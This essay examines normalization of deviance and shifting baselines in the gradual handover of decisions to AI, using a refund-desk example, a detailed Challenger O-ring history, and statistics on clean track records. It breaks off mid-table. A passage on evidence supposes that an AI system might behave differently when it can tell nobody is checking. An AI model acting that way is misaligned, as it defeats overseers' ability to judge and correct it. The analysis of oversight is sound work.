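# Normalization of Deviance and Shifting Baselines in the Stepwise Handover of Decisions to AI

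## Normalization of deviance, shifting baselines and delegation to AI: the basic ideas

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group repeatedly judges a departure from its own expectations acceptable, until the departure counts as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Shifting baseline syndrome is the tendency to measure change from the conditions one first knew, so earlier losses go unnoticed. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described it in 1995 as a habit of his own profession.

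Normalization of deviance and shifting baselines both concern drift, a gradual change in practice or standards that nobody chose as a whole. They apply to AI because organizations tend to hand decisions to machines in small steps. A company might let software suggest answers, then act under supervision, then act alone.

### Two ways for normal to move

Vaughan's case is the standard example of normalization of deviance. Engineers inspect a rocket booster after a flight and find that hot gas has eaten into a rubber seal, which the design had not predicted. They calculate that the joint will still hold and approve the next flight. After several more damaged seals, they treat such damage as normal for a healthy booster. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) explained that engineers "normalized" information when they first read it as a sign of danger, then analyzed it and reclassified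 it as acceptable in official decisions. An anomaly is a result that departs from what the design or rule predicted, and a standard is the rule or limit for judging whether a result is acceptable. In normalization of deviance, the anomaly keeps occurring and people loosen the standard until the anomaly counts as acceptable.

In shifting baseline syndrome, by contrast, the baseline (the past state against which someone measures a change) moves because a new person sets it. A scientist who starts work in 1980 takes that year's fish catches as the natural state of the sea and worries when they halve. Her successor, who starts in 2010, takes the halved catch as natural and worries only about further losses.

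Normalization of deviance and shifting baselines differ in what people know. In *System Effects*, a later chapter that compares the loss of the shuttle Challenger with the loss of Columbia in 2003, Vaughan stresses that everyone at NASA knew about the technical problems and their histories. The engineers who objected on the eve of the Challenger launch had in earlier years recommended flying with damaged seals. They already knew the record and relied on it, treating each safe return as a precedent for the next approval. The scientists Pauly describes either lack the record or discount it. In a conversation that the conservation group Oceana published as *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly complained that many of his colleagues dismiss information about the past as anecdote.

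The processes can also run one after the other. A first decision that succeeds, or just doesn't visibly fail, sets a precedent, and the people who made it become committed to it. Later decisions build on it until no one has to defend the practice. Then staff leave and others replace them. Vaughan describes some newcomers who take over the practice without questioning it, and others who find it odd but go along once colleagues explain the reasoning and tell them that this is how things work here. NASA's leadership also changed. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the last chapter of Vaughan's 1996 book, where she observed that few of the top administrators who had lived through the lessons of Challenger were still in post.

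Once that has happened, objecting is harder for newcomers than it was for the original doubters, because newcomers must discover that the standard changed before they can argue about whether the change was wise.

### People who followed the rules

Many writers use "normalization of deviance" for staff who cut corners. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* applies it to workers who ignore inconvenient security rules while their organization tolerates this. He drew on a list of factors by John Banja, who writes about healthcare, that includes the belief that the rules are stupid and inefficient. Even Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the concept as deviation from safety protocols, although the same article reports that NASA consistently followed its own decision-making structure.

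Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she chose NASA as an example of an organization breaking rules to reach its goals, because the presidential commission on the accident had reported rule violations. But when she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures, she found that all three complied.

One of the misunderstandings was over the word "waive". In 1985, after serious seal damage on a flight, NASA managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before each later flight up to Challenger. Members of the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA a waiver was a signed, recorded document that allowed an exception to a rule after engineers had done an extra review. The constraint existed to trigger that review, not to stop flights as the commission had supposed.

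Vaughan describes what she saw as "conformity". The "deviance" in her term refers to hardware that departed from predictions, and to how the decisions looked to outsiders after the shuttle was lost. Insiders were confident partly because they had followed every procedure and so believed they had done all they could to assure safety.

An auditor who searches for violations in an organization where deviance has become normal will find a complete file with all the signatures in place, so safeguards have to catch more than violations. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply this point to companies that build AI and conclude that new rules and compliance checks are unlikely to be enough on their own. They argue by analogy with three past disasters, so their paper is more a reason to look for the pattern in AI companies than a measurement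 of it.

### Delegation as a scale

Delegation here means letting a machine make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. It comes in degrees. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of underwater robots, defined ten levels of automation. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they did so to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

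SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, reproduces the scale in its usual condensed form. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it suggests many ways to do the task, at level 3 it ranks them, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. At higher levels it acts first, and the human may or may not hear of it afterwards. By level 10 it does the whole task without direction. For most purposes four steps are enough: advice, action with approval, action with a veto, and action without review.

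A more recent scheme, Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), classifies agents (AI systems that take actions, such as browsing the web or running code) by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper illustrates these roles with a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, keeping the request and the agent's model and tools the same throughout. As an operator, she plans the work herself, and the agent offers search terms or a summary when she wants one. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it needs a password, hits an obstacle or needs her approval for something consequential. As an observer, she can only read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

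Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A capable agent can still consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on simple tasks. A firm may move up the scale because its software has improved, but the move is still the firm's decision. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

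A single scale of automation is a simplification. Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on two separate axes and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. For example, a system might pay bills by itself while staff still have a spending cap, a readable log and a working stop button. The gaps between levels also vary in size. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval from a user may pose much the same risk as one that needs none.

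### A refund desk moves up the scale

An imaginary retailer receives 1,000 refund claims a week, and clerks read and decide all of them. Over a few years the firm makes the changes below, each for a sensible reason.

| Step | Sheridan and Verplank's levels | What changes | The reason at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2 to 4 | Software recommends payment or refusal; a clerk decides | Clerks work faster and treat similar claims alike |
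| Approval | 5 | Software prepares the decision and sends it when a clerk clicks | Clerks had followed 97 recommendations in 100 |
| Veto | 6 | Software settles claims under £50 after an hour unless a clerk objects | Clerks now reject only 1 prepared decision in 100, and mistakes cost little |
| No review | 7 and above | Software settles claims under £50 at once, and later all claims under £200; clerks check fifty a month | Clerks hardly ever used the veto, and few customers complained |

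If nine claims in ten are for less than £200, software now settles 900 a week before anyone sees them. A manager who blocked the veto step would have had to explain why the firm should pay people to click on decisions they accepted 99 times in 100.

The figures behind the steps are weaker evidence than they look. The 97 per cent agreement came from clerks who read the claim and decided for themselves, while the 99 per cent came from clerks who saw a finished decision and a button. The rise may mean that the software had improved, or that the clerks had stopped reading, a problem that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping and list as unsolved for approvers. The unused veto is even weaker evidence, because clerks who do not look at the decisions will not object to them. Complaints leave out customers who accepted a wrong refusal. As the figures improved, each step removed some of the human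 attention that the firm would have needed to judge the next one.

Normalization of deviance could occur at any stage. Suppose the firm had said at the start that it would halt the project if the software got more than 1 claim in 100 wrong. The first audit finds 1.5 wrong per 100. The team traces the excess to blurred photographs of receipts, documents an exception, as its procedure allows, and continues. The team then compares the next audit's result with 1.5, although everyone remembers the original limit and can explain why it no longer applies.

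Then the head of refunds leaves, and her successor has never worked in a department where clerks decided claims. When the successor proposes to cut the monthly check from fifty claims to twenty, she compares twenty with fifty. A colleague from the early days might have compared it with the 4,000 or so claims that people once read every month. The successor's baseline has shifted, and the department has probably also forgotten the history of the 1 per cent limit.

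No one at the firm decided that software should settle nine refunds in ten. The support manager considered whether clerks would benefit from a recommendation. The finance department considered whether errors under £50 mattered, and a year later whether £200 was much different. If someone had put the whole change to the directors, they might well have agreed to it, because refunds are small, customers like quick answers, and the firm can repay a mistake. But they would also have had to consider how to reverse it. The reversal cost, which is what it would take to return a delegated decision to people, was close to nothing at the advice step. By the end, it included hiring and training clerks to do work that hardly anyone at the firm had done.

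### Whether control can go without a step that feels like losing it

Here, control over a decision means being able to notice when it goes wrong, stop it, and take it back. At each step, the refund desk keeps some of these abilities through a monthly check, an off-switch and a few experienced clerks. But it has less of each ability than a year earlier, and no one can point to the date when what remained became too little. Can people lose control this way even though no single step feels like losing it?

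Vaughan reports that each of NASA's decisions seemed correct and unremarkable on its own, and that the people who made them saw only in hindsight that they all led in the same direction. The warning signs came one at a time during daily work, which made the pattern hard to detect until it was too late. In an interview with Davies (1996), she said that the same principle applies "across the board", from large organizations down to families.

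It is much less clear how often this happens. Researchers mostly study such slopes after they have led to disaster. Barkett and colleagues concede that their three cases show how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure, and Vaughan notes that less is known about organizations that start down a slope and turn back. A few accident investigations are also not enough to establish what happens when users approve more and more of an AI agent's actions, or when AI developers revise their own safety limits.

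Drift can also look the same in a firm's records as a handover based on warranted trust, which is reliance that matches the evidence of how a system performs in the conditions at hand. A refund desk whose software had become better than its clerks would have gone through the same four steps in the same order, with the same signatures. The two desks would differ in whether anyone was still reading the claims when the firm collected its evidence.

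## How an anomaly becomes an accepted risk: the Challenger O-rings

NASA kept records of nearly every decision about the part that destroyed Challenger, so readers can trace how the standard changed over nine years. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, collected memos, test results and testimony about the joints in the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Vaughan later studied the same archive and interpreted it differently.

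Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders filled with fuel. Where two cylinders met, a metal tongue on one fitted into a slot on the other. Two rubber O-rings sealed the gap, with the secondary ring behind the primary as a backup. Putty in the joint shielded the rings from burning gas, and neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch them.

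### The joint opens in a test

In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel held, but instruments showed the two sides of the joint bending apart instead of pressing together as the design calculations had predicted. This "joint rotation" opened a gap of up to 52 thousandths of an inch and took pressure off the rings just after ignition.

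Thiokol reported the result, judged that it would cause no significant problems and scheduled no further tests to check. Marshall's engineers disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed. The first, in January 1978, called for tighter joints to prevent "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The second, a year later, reported that the secondary ring could lose contact with its sealing surface. The Commission found no reply to the memos, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. When Ray showed the data to a company that made O-rings, its staff said NASA was asking the ring to do more than its design allowed.

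In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for full-scale motor firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F and a burst test with one ring removed. The shuttle program answered that its existing tests, with larger rings and thicker shims (metal strips that tighten the joint), were enough. That November it listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could kill the crew but that it had a backup. In the same entry, the program admitted that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

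### The backup disappears from the paperwork

After the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The ring was in a field joint, a booster joint that technicians close at the launch site. No recovered booster ever showed worse damage to a primary ring in a field joint. Nobody reported the damage at NASA's top-level review before the next flight, and the Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

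In December 1982, after new high-pressure tests, Marshall's managers accepted what Ray had argued for five years and removed the "R". The joint now depended on a single seal. Shuttle rules required such systems to bring the crew home even after a failure, so NASA needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied this and remembered the boosters as one of the program's smallest worries.

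NASA had formally recognized a greater danger by relabeling the joint, but its staff went on judging it as if it had two seals. Marshall's managers still thought that the backup would work unless several parts were at the bad end of their tolerances, a qualification that appeared in neither the list nor the waiver. The Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for flying on one seal told investigators that he thought the joint was still classified 1R. Several documents at Thiokol and Marshall also kept the old label.

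### Five steps from damage to launch

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a five-step cycle: a signal of potential danger, an official act acknowledging it, a review of the evidence, an official act accepting the risk, and a launch.

Flight 41-B, in February 1984, is a complete example. Inspectors found charring up to 0.05 inches deep on a field joint's primary ring. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the problem. Engineers then calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held in a laboratory test. On 30 March, a week before the next flight, the top-level review approved the launch while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

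The review had replaced the original expectation of no erosion with a limit of 0.090 inches. The table, drawn from the Commission's record, shows how later reviews judged new damage.

| Review | New damage | What the reviewers relied on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints; first sign of heat on a secondary ring | The 1984 review, "limited exposure" and the backup ring | Acceptable risk |
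| July 1985 | A nozzle joint's primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring lost 0.032 | An explanation that the pre-flight leak test had been too gentle to expose a bad seal | Fly, with a stronger leak test |
| November 1985 | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints; more nozzle erosion | Nothing on record: the top-level review did not mention it | Fly |

The February 1985 entry cites the 1984 decision as its authority. It also cites the backup ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on more than two years earlier. Lawrence Mulloy, the project manager who imposed and then repeatedly waived the 1985 launch constraint, told the Commission that the constraint required him to check whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", which grew with each accepted flight.

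Engineers did real work in these rounds, and revising a limit after a good test is reasonable. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, which gave a wider margin than the original 5 per cent or so. But the limit of 0.090 inches held only if the ring sealed before gas struck it. The ring in the table's second row never sealed, so gas flowed around it and removed far more. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, he should have doubted it for the field joints too. He answered that the leak test explained the nozzle failure, and that the field joints already had the stronger test.

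The stronger leak test also blew holes in the putty that focused hot gas on the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure, the share of flights with nozzle ring damage rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew of the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because it showed that the primary ring was sealing.

Vaughan's cycle fits 1984 and 1985 better than the earlier years. According to the Commission's evidence, the 1981 erosion did not reach Marshall's tracking system or the top-level review, and nobody answered Ray's memos. The joint first became acceptable with much less formal review than the cycle suggests.

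### Mixed, weak and routine signals

According to Vaughan, the order in which the evidence arrived kept experienced engineers from being more alarmed. One of the three kinds of signal Vaughan distinguishes in *System Effects* is the mixed signal, in which flights with little or no damage follow a damaged one, so engineers believe they have understood the problem. After the erosion of 1981, inspectors found no more in the field joints for seven flights, although one pair of boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that engineers accepted the damage, tested it, thought they knew the cause, and then saw the next launch go well.

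A signal is weak when the circumstances seem too unusual to recur. In January 1985 the shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and Thiokol's engineers found that leaking gas had blackened the grease between two rings with soot. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely. But it also described the weather as the worst temperature change in Florida's history and judged the condition "not desirable but acceptable".

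Thiokol followed this up with a bench test that June. At 100°F, an O-ring kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The joint had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall in August, but did not mention temperature when it gave a presentation on the seals there in September.

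Finally, a signal becomes routine when it occurs so often that people take it as a sign that the machine is working as predicted. By late 1985 seal damage had become an administrative burden. Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months, and in December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring reports, although a task force was still looking for a fix. When Rogers asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed this, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem closed. Because of this entry, which Mulloy called an error, the quality staff did not remind anyone of the problem at Challenger's pre-launch reviews.

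### Production pressure and structural secrecy

The work group's decisions are the first of three layers in Vaughan's explanation. The second is what she calls the culture of production. NASA began with a purely technical culture, but political and budget decisions turned it into one that combined engineering with cost and schedule. The agency needed to keep its launch dates to secure money from Congress each year. Despite this pressure, it still stopped flights when a danger was plain, as it did to repair a cracked fuel duct. But it would not give up time and money to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

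NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly because its bid was cheap, although evaluators ranked it last of four on design, development and verification. Thiokol set up a task force on the O-ring seals in August 1985. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the task force's work with the word "HELP!" He complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to it and that other departments were resisting.

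Vaughan's third layer is structural secrecy, the way division of labour and hierarchy hide a problem's seriousness without anyone concealing it. Before each flight, evidence passed up through four levels of review: the contractor, project managers at Marshall, the program office in Houston, and NASA headquarters. Each level relied on the analysis of the one below. In February 1985, project managers received an 18-page briefing that highlighted temperature as a concern. Headquarters received a single chart that did not mention temperature. NASA's safety staff could not correct such summaries because they depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests.

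How problems were classified had a similar effect. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the program office, expected any flight anomaly to be formally reported to him. He told the Commission that the booster project had sent him no reports of erosion because it had not classified erosion as an anomaly. Accepting the damage had thus kept it from being reported to him.

Vaughan's claim that everyone at NASA knew about the problem is right about the existence of the damage, at least as far up as headquarters, but too strong about how many people understood its seriousness. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed briefing that listed all the earlier damage, called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" and concluded that flying was safe. But John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, referred to the "secret seal", and NASA's former administrator said that he had had no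 specific concerns about the joint. The Commission blamed managers at Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of passing them up.

### The eve of the launch

At an ordinary review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready, and NASA's managers tested its case. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit at the launch pad. In the Commission's account of that evening's teleconference between Thiokol and NASA, the burden of proof shifted from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to stop.

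That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not support the conclusion. Someone pointed out that soot had passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol seal engineer, said he could not quantify his concern when asked to do so.

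Thiokol's team left the call, saying they needed five minutes, and stayed off for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that no one was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol returned to the call with a recommendation to launch.

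Lund explained his change of mind by saying, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Until then, he said, they had always had to prove that they were ready, and he noticed the reversal only days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the proof was impossible. Five of Challenger's joints did not fail the next day, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

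Mulloy explained that he expected the engineers to make the case because NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joint, and Thiokol was asking for one the night before a flight, after 24 successful launches. From his point of view, the existing practice was the standard and the engineers wanted to change it. Years of accepting the joint had made flying the default, so anyone who wanted to depart from it had to supply the evidence.

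A temperature limit already existed, but the participants disagreed about what it covered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified only between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold.

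The engineers' own limit of 53°F was also weak, because it was only the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. They defended it with data they had used to support earlier launches, as Aerossurance points out. Better evidence was available, but the participants compared only the flights with damage, which had taken place at 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Commission also counted the undamaged flights and found heat damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 at 63°F or below.

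Challenger launched with the joint at about 31°F. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official above him, had heard of Thiokol's objection. Mulloy considered the objection a matter for his own level and thought the teleconference had settled it.

### Bad managers or a normal organization?

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident mainly blamed management. It found that NASA and Thiokol had failed to respond to warnings, and that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". Feynman compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette, in which each survival encourages the player to lower his standards a little. Vaughan rejects the comparison. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, she writes that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced the people involved that flying was safe, and in *Theorizing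 disaster* she attributes the disaster to "mistake, not misconduct".

The two accounts are closer than these phrases suggest, since the Commission also criticized NASA's weak safety organization and crowded launch schedule. Vaughan objects that it still attributed poor communication to individual middle managers and the schedule to NASA's own leaders, without naming the White House and Congress, whose decisions on money and goals lay behind the schedule. The accounts imply different remedies. If managers knowingly gambled, replacing them and threatening their successors should help. But in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that deterrence fails once deviance has become normal, presumably because people who think they are acting properly do not expect punishment.

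The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's cultural explanation understates the role of power. Much of the record supports him. Ray was right in 1977 but could not make anyone reply. Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted he had not told "the right people". On the evening before the launch, after NASA, the customer, expressed displeasure, four Thiokol managers reversed a recommendation against launching that, according to Boisjoly, every engineer in the room had supported.

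Vaughan has a good reply for the years before that evening. In June 1984 Marshall, the powerful customer, was more cautious than Thiokol. Marshall said that the design needed to change, and Thiokol's engineers would not agree that a change was mandatory. Boisjoly, who fought hardest to stop the Challenger launch, testified that test results on the backup ring had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions. Managers did not have to silence the engineers for the earlier flights to go ahead.

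The evening before the launch is harder to explain without managers' power over engineers, and Vaughan faults the Commission for not mentioning how that power stifled the engineers' input. She wrote this after the loss of Columbia, so it may partly be a concession to critics like Perrow. Culture and power are also hard to separate in what the engineers did. Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, and he left the meeting feeling "badly defeated". No one spoke up when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed with the new recommendation to launch.

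## What a run of uneventful steps proves, and why small changes go unnoticed

On the eve of the Challenger launch, Lawrence Mulloy counted 24 successful launches as a reason to fly. A run of successes is evidence of safety, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### What 24 safe flights can prove

Suppose every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Even a dangerous vehicle can have a lucky run, so statisticians conventionally find the value of p at which n safe flights in a row would happen only 5 times in 100, and treat higher values as implausible. They call this value the 95 per cent upper bound. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is more than about 30.

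After 24 flights without a fatal accident, the exact 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of such accidents is 11.7 per cent. The launches Mulloy counted were therefore too few to rule out an average of one fatal accident in every nine flights.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n shortcut to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. After 50 operations without complications, a surgeon still cannot rule out a complication rate of 6 in 100.

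After the accident, Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also cited range safety officer Louis Ullian, who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and he doubled such rates for the shuttle because it had two boosters.

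| Chance of losing a shuttle on each flight | Where the estimate comes from | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | Mature solid rockets, two per shuttle | 38% |
| 2 in 25 | All solid rockets on record, two per shuttle | 14% |

The managers' and engineers' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but 24 safe flights barely help to choose between them. Someone who was sure that one of the two was right, and thought them equally likely at the start, should have put the odds at 56 to 44 in the managers' favour after those flights. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights to bring the upper bound down to the engineers' figure, and about 300,000 to bring it down to the managers' figure.

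The engineers did not all agree. For the shuttle's main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

NASA officials objected that the record of unmanned rockets did not apply, and that crewed programs relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman answered that the same officials relied on history when they cited their past success. He also asked why judgment had led managers and engineers to such different numbers.

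The officials were partly right, because an upper bound is not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new one on 167 patients, and none reacts. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues start from the old agent's record, add the new patients, and estimate the risk at 0.022 per cent.

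For the shuttle, outside knowledge would have been less reassuring. If an engineer had treated the history of other solid rockets as equivalent to 50 shuttle flights with two losses, adding the shuttle's 24 safe flights would have given two losses in 74, or 2.7 per cent. That is still thousands of times the managers' figure.

A long run without alarms also affects how people should interpret the first one. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If her doctors had taken the 3/n bound as the test's false-alarm rate, they would have put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8 per cent. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate, the chance was 5.3 per cent. Overstating a test's false-alarm rate makes a real alarm easier to dismiss, even though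 it may seem cautious.

### When the next step differs from the last

The formula holds only if every trial happens under the same conditions. Challenger's joints were far colder at launch than on any earlier flight, so the formula could not give an upper limit on the risk of that launch from the 24 safe flights before it.

Each step in a handover of decisions usually changes the situation. Imagine an AI agent that handles 100 tasks a month. Each month its owner gives it slightly harder work, and its failure rate doubles, starting from 1 task in 100,000. After nine months it has finished 900 tasks, and there is a 60 per cent chance that none has failed. If none has, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 0.33 per cent. But the tenth month's tasks fail at a rate of 0.51 per cent, so there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure that month. The doubling is invented, but whenever risk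 rises with scope, a clean record comes mostly from easier work than the agent is now doing.

A system may also behave differently once it has more opportunity. If a cashier has never been alone with the till, the shop owner learns little from the absence of theft. While clerks approve every refund, a clean record reflects their checks as well as the software's decisions. Trials cannot reveal failures that require access the system does not yet have, such as the power to move money or delete files. An AI system might also act differently when it can tell that nobody is checking. Its owner would then learn nothing more about its unsupervised behaviour by running more supervised trials.

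The length of a clean run also depends on what people count as a failure. Feynman found an example in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, counts a cracked blade as a failure and lets an engine run for only half as long as two test engines have run without a failure. NASA found its earliest cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power and set the limit for blades at that time. The cracks could have started well before then, because the last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds. Later tests found some at 1,150 seconds.

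NASA then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, because cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman acknowledged that the argument might be correct. But the perfect record came from changing the definition, so NASA could not use it as evidence that the new definition was safe.

### Near misses that feel like successes

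The arithmetic above counts each flight as either a success or a disaster, but a flight that returns with damage is more informative than a clean one. Feynman pointed out that if the true risk was not tiny, near failures should appear within a reasonable number of flights, and that NASA had seen some. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk at Georgetown University, tested how people use such information.

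In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance had prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and only the manager who failed was rated significantly differently.

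The next experiments gave people a choice between a safer and a riskier option. In one of them, both groups read the same data on failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses, according to the online supplement to Dillon and Tinsley's paper. People with near-miss information were more inclined to choose the riskier option.

They did so because they felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from mental associations, while the estimate comes from applying rules. If they are right, a review board could keep the same risk figure on file for years while its members became increasingly willing to go ahead. This gap also weakens the defence that people were sensibly learning from a good outcome, since that learning would have changed their estimate.

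*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) covers decisions about floods and hurricanes. According to the press release on Newswise, people who had previously escaped harm by chance chose less flood insurance, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate. Professional risk experts behaved like the general public.

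A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. This held for decisions about evacuating a home, booking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the two readings "resilient" and "vulnerable", and notes that any near miss can be read either way.

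NASA officials saw the O-ring damage as a sign of resilience. Erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and they called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the seal to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load. The design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

Most of this evidence comes from imagined scenarios rather than real events. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 Florida residents by telephone as the storm approached in 2019, and questioned 255 of them again several months after it missed the state. Those 255 were less worried about flooding than before. But people probably worry less after any storm has passed, and the drop in worry does not show that they would prepare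 less for the next one. Dillon herself cites a study of South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm had little effect on whether they evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year.

Organizations can do better than the people in the experiments. Aviation authorities have an official category for incidents that caused no accident but could have affected safety. Research by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, reported in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), found that airlines learn from such incidents, though less than they could.

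### Review that falls by 5 per cent a quarter

A near miss gives people something to notice, but a slow decline in checking may not. Suppose a company's staff start by reviewing every decision its software makes, and each quarter the share they review falls by 5 per cent of its current level. The company has an alarm that rings if the share falls by 10 per cent.

| Quarter | Share of decisions reviewed | Fall since last quarter | Fall since the start |
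|---|---|---|---|
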